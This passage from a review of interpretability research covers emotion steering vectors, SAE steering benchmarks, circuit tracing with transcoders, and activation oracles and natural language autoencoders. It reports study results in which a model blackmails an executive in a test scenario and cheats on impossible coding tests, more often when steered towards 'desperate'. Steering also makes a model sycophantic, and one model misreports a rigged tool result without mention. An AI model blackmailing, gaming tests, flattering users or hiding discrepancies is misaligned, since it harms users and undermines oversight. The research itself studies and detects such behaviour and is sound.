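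The vectors influenced the model's stated preferences. The researchers asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and calculated an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

The effects on misconduct were larger. One test adapted the scenario used on Claude Haiku 4.5, in which an AI assistant can blackmail an executive over an affair. The team used an early version of the model because the final one recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. In another test, the model had to write a function that added up lists of numbers faster than was realistically possible. It could either admit that it had failed or cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test lists. A steering strength of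 0.05 here means 5% of an activation's typical length.

| Edit at strength 0.05 | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The pattern held across seven impossible coding tasks. Cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" at −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. In the example the team examined with "desperate" added, the model cheated without any visible sign of desperation in its reasoning. Subtracting "calm" left more obvious traces, such as outbursts in capital letters.

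Other vectors had less predictable effects. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Blackmail peaked when the team added a little of the "angry" vector and declined when they added more. At high strengths, the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

Making the model calmer would not be enough to solve these problems, because adding the "calm", "happy" or "loving" vector made it more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to agree with users who were wrong. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the normal model politely disagreed, but with "loving" added it called the ability a gift. Subtracting these vectors reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher.

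### What a successful edit establishes

The blackmail experiment shows that adding the "desperate" direction is sufficient to make blackmail more likely in that scenario. It doesn't establish whether the same direction leads the model to blackmail when it isn't steered. A strong edit can also produce activations that would never occur in ordinary use.

Sofroniew and colleagues also ran six versions of the scenario 50 times each without steering, and found that the "desperate" vector tended to be more active on the prompts that led to more blackmail. Subtracting the vector eliminated blackmail in the scenario shown in the table, which suggests that the behaviour may depend on the vector.

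Subtracting a fixed amount of a direction is a weaker test than ablation because it can remove more of the direction than was present and push the activation the opposite way. Adding the "calm", "happy" or "sad" direction also reduced blackmail, so a reduction after an edit does not show what usually causes blackmail. The evidence makes it plausible that the "desperate" direction contributes to blackmail in normal operation, but does not show which computations make it active or how it leads to the decision.

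### AxBench and the replies to it

For a developer who only wants to change a model's behaviour, the relevant comparison is with prompting and fine-tuning. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark for this purpose using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the automatic labels of public SAE latents. The steered model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its reply. A language model then gave the reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the team combined the three with a harmonic mean:

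score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. This scoring heavily penalises steering that inserts the concept but ruins the answer. In a later experiment, for example, a model whose "China" latent was clamped to a high value recommended sights in Beijing to someone who had asked about Montgomery, Alabama. The reply got full marks for the concept but scored 0 overall.

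Averaged over the four layers, prompting scored 0.894, directions from a difference of averages scored 0.239, and SAE latents scored 0.165. The best steering method, *ReFT-r1*, scored 0.543. ReFT-r1 learns a direction from labelled examples and trains that direction both to detect the concept and to produce suitable replies.

Good detectors were often poor at steering. A linear probe's direction ranked texts containing a concept above texts without it about 94% of the time, but scored only 0.098 when the team steered with it. Using labelled examples to choose a better latent for each concept raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score, to 0.157.

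Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the SAE's result. The other methods learned each concept from examples written to match its label. The SAE had to use the latent with that label, even if the label was inaccurate.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that the benchmark used many of the wrong latents. They distinguish *input features*, which mainly detect tokens in the text, from *output features*, which mainly affect what the model writes next. To tell them apart, they list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most. They then strengthen the latent on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measure how likely the best-ranked of those tokens becomes. They call this the latent's *output score*.

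One latent responded strongly to the word "primary" but had an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it changed little at first and eventually made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another latent, with an output score of 0.81, promoted "hair", and strengthening it by a suitable amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones, and few latents had high scores for both roles.

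The table gives benchmark scores for the larger Gemma model. *LoRA* is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
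| SAE, only output scores of 0.1 or more | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement over the original result. But at layer 31, most of the increase appeared when they repeated the experiment, before filtering out any latents. They suggest this may be because they sampled different instructions or because the language model's ratings are unstable. The filtered scores also cover only the latents that passed the filter, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts. The filter does seem to help, especially at layer 20, but it accounts for only part of the improvement over the original result.

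*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) replaced the automatic labels with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their questions on Stack Exchange. The researchers took posts from 11 forums and looked for latents that were active mainly on posts with a particular tag. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, discarded latents with low output scores, and used the 50 best matches. On several forums, clamping these latents in Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as the benchmark's figure for LoRA and well above its figure for a difference of averages. Prompting still did better, and the researchers could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its public SAEs.

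The claim that SAEs can beat simple baselines is uncertain because the LoRA and difference-of-averages figures came from the original concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, perhaps because the tags are simpler, and the other methods might have scored higher on them too. However, some of the ratings were probably too low. One reply, steered with a "cavalry" latent, replaced a chicken with a horse, but the language model judging it gave no points for the concept.

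Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate strength for each latent, but this is unlikely to explain the difference. Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept in the original benchmark, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as using one strength for all.

SAE steering did beat prompting in a narrower test in Morise's *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026). The goal was to make the model ask a particular kind of question about a topic, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. For each of seven kinds, Morise recorded how often each latent was active across at least 10,000 example questions. An algorithm then combined latents into a vector meant to bring the latents' activity closer to that pattern, while limiting how far the activity departed from the pattern for questions in general.

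These vectors made Gemma 2 9B produce the intended kind of question more often than a prompt did for five of the seven kinds. Morise counted only settings that kept the questions almost perfectly fluent and well formed. Stronger steering generally produced more questions of the right kind until the writing deteriorated. The reported figures are the best over many steering strengths, which gives steering an advantage over a single prompt.

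| Study | Concepts | Choice of latents | SAE steering compared with prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Automatic labels | The latent with that label | Far worse |
| Arad and colleagues | The same labels, after filtering | Effect on a neutral prompt | About half the score |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Forum tags | Match with tagged posts, then effect on a neutral prompt | Worse |
| Morise | Seven kinds of question | A combination fitted to thousands of examples | Better for five of seven |

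The first three studies used the same scoring formula, while Morise had a language model assign each question to one of the seven kinds. Writing a question that counts as being about causes is easier than working an arbitrary concept into an unrelated answer. The later studies also put more effort into choosing latents. Public dictionaries evidently contain some good steering directions, but the two most recent studies needed labelled data to find them, which removes much of the SAE's advantage over a difference of averages.

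### Labels that miss a latent's effect

Researchers commonly choose latents for steering by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, the latents that track a behaviour most closely are not the best set for steering it. The paper suggests also including latents that represent parts of a concept split across several latents.

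Such scores can even have the wrong sign. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares an activity-based coefficient with the measured steering effect of small edits. Among the latents with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the size of the steering effect. It had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

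The two latents for "green" had similar labels but different effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that a single latent's effect can also change with the strength of the edit. One latent in Qwen3-1.7B was most active on disclaimers in which the model says it has no personal thoughts or emotions. Without steering, 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. Steering with the latent at a strength of 500 lowered this share to 34.4%, although it should have raised it if the latent caused the disclaimers. Many of the steered replies took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead.

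Most of those philosophical replies were also repetitive. Only 12 of 96 passed a check for varied wording, compared with 89 of 96 unsteered replies. A standard detector for loops and very short outputs flagged none of the philosophical replies, so a researcher who relied on it would have counted them all as coherent.

A latent in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner evidence. When the researchers weakened it, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of replies and every reply used a collective "we", while the writing stayed almost as varied as before. The researchers also searched the 50 top-ranked latents in the Qwen model and found no more that changed its style without much damage to its writing. This does not show that such latents are rare, because edits strong enough to change that model's style had usually already damaged its writing.

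Testing latents one at a time can also miss damage that appears only when several are edited together. Suppressing any one of three latents in Qwen left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but replaced its contents with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount. It never happened in 360 replies with five other sets of three latents. The size of the edit therefore cannot explain this failure.

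### Predicting side effects

Steering can improve a model's behaviour, but it can also weaken the model's safeguards. Testing every latent for such side effects takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for warning signs they can measure before steering.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) examines which latents respond to edits, and reports that the geometry of a latent's direction helps predict how strong an edit it needs. In a model with 9 billion parameters, only 2.7% of the latents tested at layer 20 failed to respond within the range of strengths tried, but 46% failed at layer 36. The researchers had already discarded latents with very little effect on the output.

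In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict two properties of steering edits, using 300 latents in each of four models. *Stability* is whether an edit changes the output logits in a similar direction from one text to the next. *Collateral spread* is how many latents in a later layer the edit disturbs, relative to the size of its effect on the output. Duan based the predictions on information available before steering, such as how close a latent's direction is to others in the dictionary, how often the latent is active, and which tokens it directly promotes.

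The predictions beat those based only on how often or how strongly a latent is active. Duan then used them to pick latents likely to be clean or messy, and steered with both groups on new texts. In GPT-2 small, the latents predicted to be clean were more stable (0.61 against 0.54, where 1 means the same direction every time) and disturbed fewer other latents. In Pythia-70M they were reliably better only on stability, and in Llama 3.1 8B only on spread to other latents, which was about a quarter lower.

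The benefit in Gemma 2 2B was small and appeared only in collateral spread. Duan used a strength of 1 in all four models, which was probably a much weaker push in Gemma than in Llama because Gemma's activation vectors tend to be much longer. Even the clean latents had a stability of only about 0.2 in both of these larger models, so the same edit changed the output in quite different ways from text to text.

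The most useful warning sign also differed between models. In GPT-2 small, it was how crowded the dictionary was around a latent's direction, while in Llama, the size of the latent's direct effect on the logits best predicted collateral spread. When Duan replaced the Llama dictionary with one four times as large, side effects remained predictable, but choosing latents by these predictions now improved stability rather than reducing collateral spread. A developer would therefore have to repeat the tests after changing either the model or its dictionary.

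## Tracing cause and effect from one feature to the next

Steering can show that a latent affects the model's answer, but not what activates the latent or how its effect reaches the output. An explanation of those steps describes a chain of causes, so it needs a stricter test than checking whether the answer changes.

### Swapping values between two sums

The theory of *causal abstraction* defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes what a more complicated system does. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this definition into an experimental test. A researcher writes the proposed explanation as an algorithm, matches each intermediate value to a place in the network, and copies the activation at that place from one run into another, as in activation patching. For the explanation to pass, the network's new output must equal the algorithm's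 output after the same swap.

One example is a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. A researcher hypothesizes that it first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network answers 6. The researcher then runs it on 4, 5 and 6, and copies the activation at that location into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the location supplies 4 + 5 = 9, the network adds the original 3, and the answer is 12.

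An answer of 12 would not confirm the explanation, because the swap would also give 12 (1 + 5 + 6) if the location held y + z. Copying from a run on 4, 5 and 7 separates the two explanations, because the first still predicts 12 and the second predicts 13. A full test covers every ordered pair of inputs, which is a million pairs even when each input is only three digits. In practice, researchers can measure *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as the share of swaps on which the network and the explanation give the same output.

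Geiger and colleagues used the method on two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The network that scored 88% partly followed the proposed logical algorithm, while the one that scored 46% showed no sign of it. The researchers had an algorithm to test because their dataset was built from one. But for most of what a language model does, nobody has a candidate algorithm, so researchers first need a way to generate explanations.

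### From autoencoders to transcoders

Cause and effect are hard to trace between SAE latents because an MLP sits between one layer's latents and the next's, and its neurons combine many inputs at once. A *transcoder* avoids this problem. It has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. The prediction is a sum of the latents' contributions, so researchers can follow each contribution to later layers separately.

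*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer 3, for example, adds up contributions from latents in layers 1, 2 and 3. This design shortens the chains of latents that a person has to read. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven steps in which every latent represented Copenhagen. The CLT replaced them with latents in layer 1. However, if the original model does build up its representation of Copenhagen in stages, the CLT hides this.

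### Building and pruning the graph

Replacing every MLP with the CLT's predictions gives a *replacement model*, which still uses the original attention layers. To study a particular prompt, the team adds back whatever the CLT failed to predict at each layer, as an *error node*, and fixes the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the model's output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

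With those parts fixed, one latent's direct effect on another is a simple product:

edge = (strength of the earlier latent) × (weight between the two latents)

If an earlier latent has strength 4 and its connection to a later latent has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to the later latent's input. The later latent becomes active if its total input exceeds its threshold. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions for one prompt as edges connecting the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens.

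Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the less important nodes. It converts each edge, ignoring its sign, into a share of the receiving node's total input, then multiplies the shares along each path. If one latent supplies 40% of a second latent's input, and the second supplies 50% of the output's input, that path has an influence of 20%. Pruning by influence typically removes nine nodes in ten, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group similar latents by hand.

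The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing the same latents' contributions inside the original model and comparing the effects with the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, using a CLT with 30 million latents. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have found the state first and then the capital, or it might have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin.

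The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which promoted a group of latents that the team labelled "say Austin". Latents for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group, which also promoted "say Austin". The shortcut led from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

The team chose its labels and groups before testing them. It then inhibited one group at a time by setting the group's latents to a negative multiple of their original strength. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected Texas. When the team inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other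 than a capital.

The last test was a swap like the one in the arithmetic example. The team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the latents for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, it inhibited the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This answer would be expected if the model looks up the state and then its capital. Other swaps also worked, although some places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention.

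These results are good evidence that the model's answer can depend on an intermediate representation of the state, but they don't show how much the model ordinarily relies on that route rather than the shortcut. The effects on other latents are weaker evidence, because the method holds the early layers at values calculated from the CLT, which makes some of the predicted effects there appear automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

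In another case, the model wrote a couplet with the first line ending in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them there and adding a latent for "green" changed the likely final word, but the same edit at other tokens had no effect. The team found such planning latents in about half the poems it examined.

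### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

Without prompt-specific corrections, the replacement model only roughly approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the research model answered correctly but without great confidence. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest CLT had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

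Two scores measure how much the error nodes matter in a graph. *Completeness* is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and latents rather than errors. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt. In a representative comparison, a CLT graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while a graph built with ordinary transcoders had 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate. If a fifth of the input at each step comes from errors, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence can be traced back through two steps.

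Newer transcoders have reported scores in a similar range or higher. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports an average replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902 over 100 prompts. A version with a separate budget of active latents for each layer scored 0.577 and 0.894. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The models and prompts differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

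Error nodes can hide the step an auditor needs to see. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, writing the request with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had activated the latents behind the refusal. Jailbreaks often use unusual text of this kind.

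The team also ablated latents in the original model to test the graph's predictions. The predicted and measured effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change and much worse many layers later.

A more basic gap is that the method doesn't explain attention. It fixes the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits why the model looked there, which is that "Aunt" came just before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent active on option B but did not show how the model had identified 1945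 as correct.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this gap by explaining attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adding the results to the graphs. Standard graphs also leave out inactive features, so researchers must already suspect which of them matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and explaining an invented answer means explaining why those features were inactive.

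### A test on a known mechanism

In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making these graphs on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Outside researchers could then try the method on a behaviour that was already understood. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested it on GPT-2 Small with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", using Goodfire's own CLT and its own version of the graph-building method. Earlier work had identified neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

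Goodfire's replacement model predicted the same token as the original 59% of the time. The graph did contain latents that promoted larger numbers, and researchers found them without the laborious experiments of the original study. But the most influential latent for one of the likely answers promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

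The latents may have split one general mechanism into special cases, much as wide SAEs split concepts. But Goodfire chose the latents using a single prompt, and acknowledges that averaging over several prompts might have given a cleaner circuit.

### Circuits made of neurons

Building the graph from the model's own neurons would avoid a transcoder's errors. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tried this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used the activations of individual neurons inside each MLP, rather than the MLP's mixed output as in earlier comparisons, and estimated each neuron's effect with a more accurate method. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to control whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. Replacing all other neurons' activations with their averages barely changed the model's preference,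 while doing the same to the 200 almost eliminated it.

The team also repeated the Dallas case on the chat version of the model. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked 23 with clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model with a different method. Steering any of the groups except "state" changed the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, weakening a single neuron usually changed the answer from the capital to the state. The agreement with Lindsey and colleagues' results makes it less likely that the two-step route is a product of the CLT.

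In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) help explain why the two methods agree. Across 13 open transcoders, they found many latents whose input and output directions closely matched those of a single neuron. In the later layers of the Gemma models, these accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activity. The remaining latents varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's own computation poorly.

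With a small trained correction, the most active neurons also reproduced the model's predictions more closely than transcoders did. Transcoders still reconstructed activations better and were far better at detecting specific two-word phrases. For 76% of these phrases, the best transcoder latent was most active on the phrase itself, while the best neuron was for almost none. Researchers therefore still have a reason to use transcoders when looking for narrow concepts or studying early layers.

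### Changing or decomposing the weights

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For a given level of performance, the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

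One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Unlike the Aunt Sally graph, this account explains why attention goes where it does.

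A second circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. The team realised that a long list should dilute this average. For instance, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 given by one bracket in 10 tokens. As predicted, the model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is stronger evidence for the team's account of the circuit than explaining an answer they had already seen.

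These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so the OpenAI team does not expect them to match leading systems. The team has begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned mappings between their activations. Through these mappings, an edit to the sparse model's signal for quotation marks changed which mark the ordinary model chose. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

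Weight decomposition instead starts from an existing model and splits each weight matrix into simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts, each of which reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. The method trains these parts so that the model needs only a few of them on any text and the rest can be removed in any combination. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) recovered known mechanisms in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which used about 205 of some 10,000 live parts per token. The method treats attention and MLP weights alike, and it found parts of attention computations that several heads share.

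With the unneeded parts removed, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on the removal method. The team also searched for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unnecessary parts. After 20 rounds of search, the model still wrote partly sensible text, but after 160 its predictions had little in common with the original model's. Some of the parts labelled unnecessary therefore still matter in combination, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search might not be desirable.

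### Beyond a single short prompt

An attribution graph explains one output token, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 graphs, each with hundreds of nodes even after pruning. Other approaches cover more inputs, but so far only for narrow tasks or small models.

| Approach | Model | Behaviour explained |
|---|---|---|
| CLT graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Individual tokens on selected prompts |
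| Neuron circuits | Llama 3.1 8B | Verb agreement in four kinds of sentence; 50 questions about capitals |
| Sparse weights | Small models of Python code | Three simple coding tasks |
| Weight decomposition | A 67-million-parameter model | Selected behaviours, such as choosing pronouns and closing brackets |

CLTs can also show patterns that hold across prompts, because the weights between latents stay the same. Most of these weights are hard to interpret, because many connect latents that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues made the weights easier to interpret by analyzing only the latents active on the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along parallel paths, then combines them into 95. The same kinds of latents and connections recur across the other sums.

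Automation reduces the work of reading graphs. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that traces neuron circuits, groups the neurons and writes a description of each group. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group latents using their descriptions, and the model found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. They also annotated 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text and had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to review. This makes it practical to search many short prompts for unexpected mechanisms, but someone still has to test each proposed mechanism by intervening on the original model.

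## Translating activations into words, and checking the translation

Someone still has to interpret an attribution graph or a list of SAE latents, but three newer tools produce words directly. An *activation oracle* answers questions about an activation, a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) writes a free-form description of it, and the *Jacobian lens* lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce. Their output can be readable but wrong, so researchers have had to find ways to check it.

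### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to accept activations as input. To use one, a researcher records an activation, v, from the model under study and writes a question with a placeholder token in front of it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add v to the oracle's own activation, h, at the placeholder, just after the second layer:

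h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The formula gives v the same length as h, so the oracle can read from layers whose activations typically differ widely in length. The oracle then answers the question as it would any other question.

The team trained its oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles had to answer questions about the instructions in the model's prompt, such as what tone it was supposed to adopt, and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive. They also had to supply the words just before or after the activation.

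An oracle can do well on such questions through *text inversion*, reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and then answering as any reader would. The team therefore also tested it on information the text did not contain. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies, then prompted them with only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. The one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. In another test, the models under study gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle found the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

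Oracles often guess, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partly remedied this by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight agreed. On a secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left an answer in only 19.4% of cases. Some oracles also answer "No" to most yes-or-no questions. One was right only half the time on a test for sycophancy, although the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 83% of the time.

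An oracle can also make up an answer based on the question it is asked. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. If a researcher asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess whatever the activation contains. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gets no question, so a reference to Russian in its output is better evidence that the model thinks this.

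### Training a description to carry an activation

An NLA consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a single activation, h, and writes a description, z, of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

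Here R(z) is the reconstructor's output.

Each training step updates both models. The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training, with the description as its input and the true activation as the correct answer. The verbaliser can't learn this way because it has to choose whole words, and nobody can adjust a word by a small amount to see whether the error falls. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the negative of the error as its reward:

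reward = −‖h − R(z)‖²

In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is the negative of the error, so if three descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the average reward is −0.4. Training then makes the third description more likely and the first less likely.

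Untrained copies of the model produced nonsense because they had never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore first trained both halves on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This *warm start* brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

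In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved, as if the two models were developing a private code. The finished NLAs showed little sign of this. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information the reconstructor uses must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

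That meaning could still be wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it describes the activation faithfully. If the verbaliser described every text about ships as a text about horses, and every text about horses as one about ships, the reconstructor could learn the swap and reproduce every activation perfectly, even from descriptions translated into French. The warm start makes such a swap unlikely, but the reward doesn't remove smaller errors of the same kind, and feedback training has a similar gap.

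### Russian replies and a wrong tool result

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on one of these transcripts and found that its descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any. The model seemed to be treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

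The team then compared five transcripts in which the model had switched to five different languages. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The prompts gave so little hint of these languages that the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, a model trained on the pairs would learn to guess a user's "real" language from faint cues. The team later found training data of this kind. This is good evidence that the descriptions had captured something real, because they led to a prediction the researchers could check outside the model.

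In the second case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and had later looked back at that answer instead of the tool's. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers therefore thought the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone.

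An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its final answer, it attended more strongly to the earlier result than to the tool's output. The graph explains where 491 came from, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model meant to hide anything. That part of the account depends mainly on where a few words appeared in the descriptions.

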